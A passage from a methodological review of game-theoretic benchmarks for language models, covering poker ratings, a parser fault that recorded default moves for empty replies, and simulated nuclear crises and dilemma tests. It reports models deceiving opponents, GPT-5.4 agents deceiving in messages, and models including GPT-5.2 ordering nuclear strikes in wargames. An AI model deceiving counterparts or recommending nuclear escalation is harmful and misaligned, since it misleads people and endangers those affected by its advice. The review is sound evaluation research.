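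An opponent this close to equilibrium gains from a model's mistakes but makes very few of its own, so the best a model can realistically do is break even. The score also doesn't measure whether the model would notice and exploit a weaker player's habits.

Tournaments between models do contain exploitable opponents. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a poker benchmark and tournament on Kaggle, its competition platform, with two players per table and no limit on bets. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes the chess event that opened the series. The public matches follow a knockout format, but the ranking comes from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. This is sensible because a model's place in a knockout depends on the draw, and a strong model can go out after one unlucky match. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another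 no-limit hold'em benchmark, found no dominant model.

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues have models write poker-playing programs rather than play the hands themselves. The programs compete at tables of six, and Claude 4 Sonnet's did best. A good result takes programming skill as well as strategy, so it isn't comparable with a score from playing hands.

### How far the rankings carry over

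A rating in card games is more useful if it predicts play in other games. *GENSTRAT* tested this on three sets of games. The first set was ten newly drawn betting games, and predictions for ten models were fixed before any match. The predicted and observed rankings had a correlation of 0.96. For ten generated card games without betting, the correlation was 0.83. The third set was six more varied games, including a board game with hidden areas, a market and a contract negotiation. Correlations for single games in this set ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, and pooling all six gave 0.95.

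As a baseline, a ranking that placed the five strongest of the ten models above the five weakest, but ordered each group at random, would reach 0.76 on average. Most of the single-game results are therefore not much better than knowing which models are strong in general, but the pooled figure is. It also exceeds the 0.72 correlation between the six games and LMArena, a general ranking based on people's votes on chatbots' answers. With LMArena scores held constant, the card ratings still correlated at 0.90 with results in the new games, although with only ten models the interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.

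The models also don't seem to win by recalling poker. If they did, the ranking should be clearest in games that resemble Kuhn or Leduc poker. Once the researchers controlled for complexity, a game's similarity to those two made no difference to how clear the ranking was. Because the games are new, the models can't have memorised solutions to them, but they may still apply general lessons about bluffing and betting, which the researchers say they don't mean to rule out.

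An individual model's results in other games can still differ sharply from its card rating. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth of ten in the three new card games. Someone choosing a model to negotiate or trade would have underrated it by looking only at its card play.

The negotiation game comes closest to deterrence, because both sides can gain or lose, each has private values, and a player can put money in escrow to back a promise. Models with higher card ratings earned more for themselves (0.82), but the ratings predicted the two sides' combined gains less well (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worse than walking away. However, deterrence depends on a threat to do harm, while escrow secures a promise to deliver. Testing deterrence would take a game in which a player can stake money on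 carrying out a threat that would hurt both sides.

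## Checking that the recorded moves are the model's own

Every rating so far depends on the recorded move being the one the model chose. A parser records the moves, and the tester has to decide what it should record when a reply contains no readable move. In the first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark, the parser recorded a default move in these cases. They later found that this default had produced apparent findings about strategy, and their 2026 revision withdraws much of what they had first reported.

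### What the first version reported

The first version, *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, had seven models play 1,855 games. Four games were meant to test different abilities:

- a bluffing game, in which each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides how high a claim it will challenge
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 7 to 15 rounds, with messages before each move
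- a word game, in which players who start from different words try to say the same word at once
- a clue game, in which one player hints at a scene and predicts how confident the other will be in its guess

A sealed-bid auction served as a control. The researchers reported three findings that did not hold up under the audit: that the models moved towards equilibrium as they played; that only Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played the prisoner's dilemma strategically; and that models good at reading a partner were bad at bluffing, with a correlation of −0.95.

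### How an empty reply became a move

A reasoning model's chain of thought and its answer usually share one output limit, which here was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Kimi K2 often used all of them on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The parser then recorded a fixed move instead of reporting an error.

| Game | What the parser recorded | How the silent model looked |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | A claim that didn't count as a bluff | Extremely honest |
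| Prisoner's dilemma | Defection | Ruthless |
| Word game | Stray text, such as the word "word" | Sometimes in agreement with its partner |
| Auction | The equilibrium bid | A perfect bidder |

In the bluffing game, the parser supplied the move in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 rows and in 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, it supplied the move in 78% of Kimi K2's rows. The limit also cut off Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, but in the bluffing game a text search could recover its moves from the fragments.

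A default can create a false trend as well as a wrong average. Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% during the prisoner's dilemma, which looked like well-timed betrayal. The first version gave Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10, against roughly zero for every other model, and suggested that its chain of thought explained the difference. The revision attributes the decline to the parser. Presumably the model reasoned longer as the history grew, and so ran out of tokens more often.

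One table in the first version showed two signs of a possible problem. It listed only 175 of the 1,280 rows in the complete record for Kimi K2 in the bluffing game, and it gave a bluffing rate of exactly zero.

### Opponents that weren't there

These are the Elo ratings that the first version printed for two of the games. Every model started at 1500.

| Model | Bluffing game | Prisoner's dilemma |
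|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1687 | 1442 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1680 | 1436 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1651 | 1320 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1571 | 1323 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1499 | 1415 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1258 | 1566 |
| Kimi K2 | 1187 | 1886 |

Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini took the bottom two places in the bluffing game and the top two in the prisoner's dilemma. Kimi K2's 320-point lead there implies that it would beat GPT-5-mini 86% of the time. A model that always defects outscores any cooperator, so it could top the prisoner's dilemma table without communicating.

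The other models' ratings were wrong too, because they were based partly on games against moves the parser had supplied. Pechon-Elkins and Chun call this the zombie-opponent effect. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5% of its prisoner's dilemma rounds, so it must have kept cooperating with an opponent whose moves were mostly defaults, and it got the lowest rating. In the bluffing game, each responding model faced six rivals, two of which had their moves largely chosen by fixed rules.

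Their remedy is a validity mask, a marker on each row that records whether the move came from the model's own reply. The revision reports ratings computed with the mask alongside the recorded ones. For a one-shot game, dropping the invalid rows is enough. In a repeated game, the tester should drop the whole match, because the opponent has already reacted to a move that wasn't the model's own.

Masking can itself bias the sample, because the replies that fit within the limit probably come from easier positions. Invalid moves can also be concentrated in certain positions. On *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test built on the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would carry a piece past the finish. A mask would remove nearly half of those positions and very few of the others.

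### The wrong equilibrium

The answer key for the bluffing game was also wrong. In that game, a player earns the number claimed for a truthful claim, earns the claim plus 2 for an unchallenged bluff, and loses 4 for a caught bluff. According to the first version, players with a secret 1, 2 or 3 should bluff 34% of the time on average, and their opponents should challenge any claim of 5 or 6.

The researchers called this an approximation, and their appendix shows that it was a poor one. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But a player with a 1 who follows the recommended plan expects about −0.43 points, and would earn 6 by claiming 4, which an opponent following the plan never challenges.

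The exact solution in the revision prescribes a definite choice for each number. It calls for always bluffing with two of the three low numbers and never with the third, which gives a bluffing rate of 2/3 for the low numbers.

This reverses the first finding. The recorded bluffing rate fell from 52% in the first two rounds to 35% in the last two, which looked like almost perfect convergence when compared with 34%. Compared with 2/3, the gap more than doubled, from 15 points to 32. Even that drift may not reflect the models' own moves, since the average includes the parser's rows.

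### One number beats the theory

The revision tested whether the fitted values of λ, which measures how sharply a model responds to payoffs, were meaningful. It fitted each candidate on 70% of the games, then used that candidate to predict bluffs in the rest. The table gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each candidate assigned to the model's actual choices. A coin flip would score 50%.

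| Model | Bluffing rate with low numbers | Model's own fixed rate | Fixed rate of 2/3 | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54.4% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 54.6% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 69.6% | 36.1% | 50.0% |

For nearly all the models, λ fell to about zero, equivalent to a coin flip. A fixed bluffing rate, which involves no strategy, predicted better every time. The equilibrium's overall bluffing rate predicted about as well only for the three models that happen to bluff about that often, and its predictions for each secret number were about as accurate as chance or worse.

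Claude Haiku bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, though it had more to gain from bluffing with a 1 than with a 3, because a truthful 1 earns less.

The method for estimating λ assumes that models choose by comparing the payoffs in the formula, and these models did not. Collecting more games wouldn't fix this, because the sample size was not the problem. In simulations where the true λ was clearly above zero, the method recovered it with little bias from 18 or more games.

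The first version found that λ best accounted for three models, but its printed figures show that it scored the models on different sets of choices. Its fit score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), equals 2*n* ln *m* for a player who picks at random among *m* actions in *n* rows. Solving for *m* gives exp(BIC/(2*n*)), which is 2.9 actions for GPT-4o-mini and 5.9 for Kimi K2, although both were supposed to be playing the same game.

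### The withdrawn correlation

The researchers had defended the −0.95 correlation by showing that it barely changed when any one model was removed. That check can't detect a fault that affects all the ratings. Leaving out both Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini still gives a correlation of about −0.95 across the other five printed ratings, but those five models earned their ratings partly in games against the two silent models. The revision withdraws the claim of a trade-off, which would need to be tested with ratings rebuilt from valid games.

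The auction control fails for a similar reason. The parser recorded perfect bids for models that gave no answer, so the auction ratings didn't measure skill either. Their near-zero correlations with the other ratings therefore can't show that the main games measured something beyond general strategic skill, which was the control's purpose.

In the word game, all seven models had ratings of exactly 1500 because the game always gives both players the same score, so every match is a draw and ratings never change. The first version concluded from these ratings that current models solve the task trivially. The word "word", which the parser recorded by mistake, was also the second most common word on which players appeared to agree, in 62 games. The conclusion that the task is trivial for current models still turned out to be right. In the 264 games where the parser could read every move, players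 agreed 99.6% of the time, and 63% of the time in the first round.

Empty replies also distorted comparisons between versions of a model. Kimi K2.5 returned none in its bluffing games, so the difference between it and its predecessor, K2, mainly reflects K2.5's ability to answer within the limit.

### Rewording the bluffing game

The first version also tested whether bluffing depended on how the prompt described the game. The original prompt described claims and challenges. One alternative used drier terms such as "report" and "verification threshold", and another gave only the payoffs. Bluffing rates fell to zero under both alternatives, from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.59 for Claude Haiku. The researchers concluded that a story triggers strategic behaviour, which disappears when the description is bare.

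In the corrected test, rewording raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 0.08 to about 0.65, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. Correcting the test therefore reversed the effect on GPT-4o-mini and eliminated the effect on Claude Haiku. Someone should have checked the transcripts after seeing four results of exactly zero, each with a standard error of zero, because the parser's default produces the same values.

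GPT-4o-mini therefore looks almost honest under one wording and plays close to the equilibrium rate of 2/3 under another. A benchmark with a single prompt would have reported one of these as the model's strategy.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues examine whether suggestive prompts explain the deception in earlier tests, where models planned it in private before committing themselves in public. They removed every mention of deception and strategy from the prompts. GPT-5.4 agents still deceived in 19% to 29% of their messages, most often when their goals were fully aligned, so suggestive prompts can't fully explain deception in such tests.

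### How many games a gap needs

A lead of 50 Elo points means winning about 57% of games, some 7.2 percentage points above an even score. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated the number of games with Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the observed win rate over *n* games misses the true rate by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting this to 5% with ε = 0.072 gives

*n* = ln(40)/(2 × 0.072²) ≈ 356 games from a single pairing.

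The study used 10 to 18 games. With 18 games, a 95% confidence interval extends about 23 percentage points either way, so only a gap of roughly 170 Elo points or more could be distinguished from chance.

Even playing 356 games only limits the error in the observed win rate and doesn't guarantee that a tester will find the gap. If the true win rate is 57.2%, the observed rate will fall below that about half the time, and a tester who requires a 7.2-point lead will then miss the difference. A standard significance test is less demanding than Hoeffding's bound, but it still needs about 380 games for an 80% chance of detecting the gap and about 510 for a 90% chance.

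The ratings in the first version had a median standard error of 40 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such ratings has a standard error of √(40² + 40²), or about 57 points, and a 95% interval of about ±111 points. An interval that wide would undermine the first version's argument that pooling all the pairings made differences of 50 points reliable.

### Checks to run, in order

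1. Read the raw transcripts next to the recorded moves, for every model in every game. An empty answer can have several causes. In *GVS5H* (2026), a coding study, six of Claude Fable 5's nine blank answers were safety refusals. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, separates replies that used up 32,768 tokens from requests that returned nothing. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally, and the main cause was replies the program couldn't read rather than illegal chess moves.

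2. Count the share of valid moves by model, game and round. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends a limit that cuts off fewer than 5% of replies, and found that unreadable answers were more than twice as common for its smallest model as for its largest (12.4% against 5.4%). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) raises the limit until the score levels off, which is a sensible way to set it. Switching off the reasoning also works, and in *Same question, different history* (2026) it raised GLM-5.1's share of complete answers from 23% to about 95%. In a game, however, that would be testing a different player.

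3. Fix a rule for missing answers before the test and log every use of it. If a share *m* of the answers is missing, counting them all as right instead of all as wrong moves the score by *m*, so a tester can print both figures. Counting unreadable replies as defections, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* does, can even reward a model for being unreadable. *GENSTRAT* substitutes a random legal move, but it did so for at most 0.33% of moves and reports an effect on ratings of about 0.01 chips a game. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of visual exploration, leaves a result out of its ranking when more than 15% of replies are affected.

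Benchmarks should report forfeits separately from other losses. In one setting of *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese chess, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 310 and 313 of 357 trials before playing a move, so those losses don't measure how well they play chess. Asking a model to try again can also affect what it does next. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) cites earlier work on software tools in which showing a model its failed action made it more likely to repeat it.

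4. Run a solver on the rules as the program implements them. A derivation on paper can contain a mistake, as the 34% target did, and the code may differ from the rules in the prompt. The cheapest test of an answer key is to compute its exploitability, which should be zero.

5. Add baselines, including a player that always returns an empty reply. This dummy would have bid perfectly in the auction and cleaned up against cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, which would have exposed the parser in an afternoon. A fixed rate for each model is the other essential baseline.

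6. Print an interval for each difference between models, and compute it by resampling whole matches. Rounds within a match depend on each other, so treating them as separate observations makes the interval too narrow. *GENSTRAT* resamples pairs of deals, and of the 47 pairs of models that met, six had results that contradicted the leaderboard. None of the six was statistically significant, including Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.4.

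## Comparing benchmark scores with conduct in simulated conflicts

Even a valid score describes only how a model plays the game it was given. The score is useful for understanding crises only if it predicts what the model does when it faces threats, signals and possible escalation without a payoff table. Two studies from 2026 approach this in opposite ways. One puts three models through long simulated nuclear crises, and the other gives fifteen models more than a thousand single decisions with known underlying payoffs.

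### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. State Alpha has the better nuclear arsenal and State Beta the larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven conflict scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a standoff modelled on Berlin. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

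On every turn, both models go through three phases without seeing the other's choices:

1. Reflection: the model assesses the situation, its own ability to forecast, and whether the opponent's signals and threats are believable.
2. Forecast: it predicts the opponent's next action and says how confident it is.
3. Decision: it announces an intended action (the signal), may add a conditional threat, and then privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal.

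The actions come from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only the descriptions, not the numbers.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
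| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of strategic nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins outright. Nine games had no deadline before turn 40. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

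| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Mean action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Mean action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
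| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It held back and lost to both rivals without one, but with a deadline it reached 450 or more in every game and won all three games against Claude. In the mineral race, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

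In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne also reports that the models deceived each other, reasoned about each other's beliefs, and treated battlefield nuclear weapons as usable, but mostly stopped short of all-out nuclear war. He concludes that threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance.

### How the study counted deception and threats

The evidence for deception is that models' signals don't always match their actions. But an opponent sees a signal only on the following turn, together with the action it was supposed to announce, so a false signal can't mislead anyone about that action. It can only affect the sender's reputation. Conditional threats can still mislead opponents, because they concern later turns.

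Payne counts an action as matching the signal if the two are within 50 points of each other, which gives strange results because the ladder is unevenly spaced. Announcing military exercises (40) and then launching a full-scale assault (80) counts as a match, but announcing a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and then carrying out a test explosion (250) does not, even though those two options are neighbours on the ladder. The same tolerance applies to forecasts, so a prediction of limited border incursions (50) counts as accurate whether the opponent lodges a protest (3) or bombs targets deep inside the country (90).

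This affects one of the main findings, that Claude built trust at low stakes and then exploited it. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200 points, but exceeded them 70% of the time between 200 and 500 and 60% of the time above that. Part of this contrast comes from the spacing of the rungs, and part comes from sorting the turns by the action taken, since a very high action will usually exceed the signal before it. A player that drew its signals and actions at random from the same range would show a similar pattern. Counting rungs instead of points, and sorting by signal as well as by action, would show how much of the evidence for the strategy remains.

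The recorded actions also include accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs and told only the side that had made the move. This happened on 46 turns. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars were accidents, since it had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. In the second game it had also signalled 725, so its choice matched its signal, yet Payne presents the turn as a surprise attack that exploited a reputation for restraint. Only Gemini deliberately chose 1000. The recorded actions therefore mix the models' choices with the program's, as the parser's default moves do in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study. If the matching figures also use recorded actions, accidents could account for up to 46 of the roughly 105 cases in which an action exceeded its signal.

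The reported rates of nuclear use need a similar correction. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but he counts every action of 450 or more, which includes the two threats at 850 and 950. He notes elsewhere that states made such threats three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon.

The finding about threats is weaker than the abstract suggests. Payne identified 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and "maintained or escalated" after the other 208 (73%). Those 208 cases combine opponents who held steady with opponents who escalated, so they can't show that counter-escalation was the more common response. Holding steady may also mean that the threat worked. For example, if a state threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and the enemy continues its conventional attacks, deterrence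 has succeeded.

The 27% figure should also be compared with the figure for turns on which nobody made a threat. GPT-5.2 had few such turns, since it made 241 of the 285 threats in about 280 turns. Constant threats without action may be easy to ignore, but that would be a finding about GPT-5.2's habits more than about threats in general.

Nuclear-level actions were no more effective, with opponents backing down after 25% of the 268. For actions of 450 or more, the main text reports 18%, while the appendix reports 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. One more case would explain the difference. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%, but even the highest rate in that range would mean that nuclear moves seldom made opponents retreat immediately in this game.

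### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the rules reward escalation. A concession widens the gap between the two players' actions, so it loses more territory than holding steady unless it persuades the opponent to de-escalate later. A player that understood how territory changes hands would therefore avoid concessions, though Payne calls their absence "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

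Territory is also zero-sum, as Payne says. Both sides can lose together only through attrition or by choosing strategic nuclear war on the same turn. Deterrence depends on outcomes that both sides want to avoid, and these rules make such outcomes rare. The simulation also leaves out commitment, one of the five abilities a reasoner needs for deterrence, because no move lets a state bind itself.

The deadline games have a last turn after which nobody can retaliate, like the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who is behind at that point has little to lose by escalating. GPT-5.2's late strikes are therefore reasonable evidence that it could look ahead. They are also evidence that it will order a nuclear strike in a fictional scenario when the rules favour one, which matters to anyone considering it as an adviser.

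The scenarios' wording may partly explain the three strategic nuclear wars, which all happened in two scenarios. In one, the leaders were told that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and in the other that "all options must be considered". Both scenarios also had deadlines. Payne concedes he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, though he thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough to make deadlines the likely cause. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate its effect.

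He also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. GPT-5.2 won 0 of 4 games without deadlines and 6 of 8 with them, but if deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. The claim that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict has even less support, because it relies on a game between two copies of Claude that ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, whose credibility was also high, played for all 40 turns.

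The models were also role-playing, and each received a biography of the leader it played. Beta's leader is described as "unpredictable", with the decision style "Intuitive with bravado". When Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used on purpose, it was repeating the description it had been given. One of the passages Payne cites as an example of Gemini's preference for unpredictability came from Claude, playing Beta.

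Payne gives three replies to the charge that he primed the models to re-enact the Cold War. First, a familiar setting lets the models draw on what they have learned about strategy. Second, every model played both sides and kept its style on each. Third, if Cold War cues had driven the play, the models should have converged on careful crisis management, but they behaved very differently from each other.

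These are good replies to the claim that the brief determined everything, but they don't explain what the models had in common. The models' shared willingness to use battlefield nuclear weapons could still come from the setting, or from an escalation ladder on which a third of the options are nuclear. No people played the game, so we can't tell whether the models were more warlike than human players would have been. Payne does cite a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario.

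### Fifteen models and 1,535 dilemmas

*GT-HarmBench* uses scenarios with known payoffs instead of a long crisis. GPT-5.1 turned suitable entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks, into stories with the structure of a two-by-two game. After filtering, 1,535 were left: 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken, 317 Stag Hunts, 180 pure coordination games, 141 Battles of the Sexes, and 28 games without conflict, included as a check.

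In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended faster deployment. In the main test, the model reads the story without the numerical payoffs and recommends an action for each side separately. It scores if the two choices together produce the highest combined payoff.

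The fifteen models did this in 61% of scenarios and failed to in 39%. The failure rate counts pairs of choices, so it overstates how often a single choice was harmful. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time and both defected 32% of the time, so about 58% of individual choices were cooperative.

The researchers then removed the stories and showed the models only the payoff tables, with the actions labelled A and B. The table below gives the percentage of games that ended in the socially best outcome. The last column shows how often each model identified a game's equilibrium when asked.

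| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs only | Chicken, story | Chicken, payoffs only | Finds the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 90 | 92 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 91 | 94 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 91 | 93 | 88 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 | 54 | 92 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 8 | 87 | 82 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 0 | 71 | 24 | 16 |

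Five of these six models never reached mutual cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas presented only as payoff tables. In stories built on the same payoffs, their rates ranged from 2% to 77%. A benchmark that used only the tables would have given the five models the same score and missed how differently they treat an arms race. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest gap, with 98% in the stories and 0% in the tables. Adding the payoff numbers to the stories, a milder change, lowered the rate of socially best outcomes in the two games by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

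The benchmark measures a model's disposition more than its capability. A model that understands a prisoner's dilemma perfectly can score 0 or 100, depending on how much weight it gives to the other player's interests.

Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, recognised the type of game only 11% of the time, yet it got a higher overall score than GPT-5.2 (72% against 63%). Across the twelve models with both results, the correlation between finding equilibria and reaching the socially best outcome is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Skill matters in the coordination games, where both players want to match. But shuffling the order of the options in these games lowered the models' scores by 10.5 points on average, so part of their success came from picking whatever was listed first.

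Individual models' overall rates were stable, typically moving by less than two points when the researchers ran thirteen of the models five times on 278 scenarios. It is less certain that every story fits its game, because GPT-5.1 selected the risks, wrote the stories and graded them. A program confirmed that 1,530 of the payoff tables have the right structure, but it didn't check the text of the stories. Two people classified 30 of the stories and agreed on 26.

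### Interventions that give away the answer

The researchers also tried to raise the score by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. They tested five such additions on six models, whose average score was 62% without them. Mentioning a contract raised the average by 3 points, and mentioning a mediator raised it by 31. The gains from mentioning messages, payments and penalties fell between those two.

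The mediator's success is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score by following the recommendation it is given. The added text says that a respected, independent mediator has recommended a particular action, and the researchers fill in the action that leads to a good joint outcome. Penalties and payments change the game, since cooperating may then have a higher payoff than defecting.

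The result for contracts is more informative about deterrence. In Chicken, telling a model that the other side had bound itself to swerve raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and a message promising to swerve raised it to 26%. *GT-HarmBench* treats this as a backfire and scores the crashes as failures, but driving straight is the best response to someone who is certain to swerve, so the models responded correctly to the commitment. The crashes happened because both sides received the same assurance and neither was bound by it. Two governments in a real crisis would be in the same position if each wrongly believed that the other had to back down.

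### The same models in both tests

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies. Both scored 91% in the stories based on Chicken, the standard model of nuclear brinkmanship, but in Payne's crises without a deadline, Gemini's average action was more than twice as high on the ladder as GPT-5.2's. That difference would be expected from the prisoner's dilemma stories, in which GPT-5.2 cooperated far more often. In the deadline games, however, GPT-5.2 was slightly more aggressive than Gemini. With only two models and different opponents, these comparisons are at most a hint.

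Payne sees "striking parallels" between the simulated crises and the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments he ran in 2025 with earlier models from the same companies. The parallel is loose, since the Claude model in the tournaments was notably forgiving, whereas he calls Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the crises, "A Calculating Hawk".

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) tries to narrow the gap between abstract games and crises by building its questions from a wargame. It separates three tasks: understanding the situation, modelling the risk an opponent poses, and producing a plan. An agent built on a language model then combines them. Separate scores can help show whether a bad decision came from misreading the map, misjudging the enemy or planning poorly, which can't be determined from a win rate. Plans are hard to grade because a wargame often has several reasonable strategies and no equilibrium to check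 them against. The three tasks also measure capability, so they would not show whether a model that understood the situation would choose to escalate.

A direct test would give a dozen or more models the same dispute as a payoff table, as a story and as a crisis lasting many turns, with the same stakes each time. The researchers would write down their predictions for the crisis before running it, as the *GENSTRAT* team did before testing its ranking on new card games. The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that all models from the same company behave alike.

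### From a score to a conflict

Even if a model solves every version of the island game from a table, that is weak evidence of how it would handle a real dispute unless several other conditions also hold.

A model in a simulated conflict has to judge the stakes correctly, which benchmark items with stated payoffs can't test. If a challenger would gain 3 when the defender yields and lose 9 in a war, and there is a 30% chance that the defender is resolute and will fight, then challenging has an expected loss of 0.6. A challenger that believes it would lose only 5 in a war would instead calculate an expected gain of 0.6.

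The right answer can also change when a third party is watching. Against one challenger, the weak defender should concede, since fighting brings −2 and conceding brings 0. But a second challenger may want another island, also worth 4. If the defender concedes and the second challenger also attacks, the defender ends with 0. If the defender fights and this deters the second challenger, it ends with −2 + 4 = 2. The threat to fight, which was not credible with only one challenger, becomes credible when the chance of deterring the second exceeds one half. Neither study tests this, and the allies in Payne's alliance scenario exist only as a sentence in the prompt.

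Small error rates also add up over longer simulations. If turns were independent, a model that makes a disastrous choice in 2% of single decisions would make at least one in 22% of twelve-turn crises and 55% of forty-turn crises. Real turns are not independent, because a model may learn from early mistakes or, as Claude did against GPT-5.2, become more confident in its reading of its opponent just before that reading proves wrong. A one-shot score contains no information about which will happen.

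Finally, benchmark scores predict conduct only if the model pursues the goal the tester assumes. GPT-5.2 could usually find an equilibrium, but it cooperated in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas presented as stories and in none of those presented as bare payoff tables. In Payne's tournament, it was either the mildest or the most aggressive player, depending on the deadline. Its goal apparently changed between these settings, while its ability to solve games did not.

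A low score on abstract games gives little reassurance that a model is safe. The score may come from a tight token limit or a missing solver, which a user could fix quickly. A model that reasons badly can also do harm, because if it can't tell a resolute defender from a weak one, it will sometimes attack the resolute one. Llama 3.2 3B looked peaceful in the Chicken stories, but when it was given only the payoffs, its rate of socially best outcomes fell from 71% to 24%.

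A high score means that the model finds the move with the highest payoff, and in some crises that move is dangerous, so a high score does not show restraint either. In the island game, the resolute defender did better by mobilising than by staying quiet even when mobilising carried a 70% chance of war, and an answer key would mark mobilising as correct. To test for restraint, a tester needs items in which escalation has the highest payoff but the instructions forbid it.
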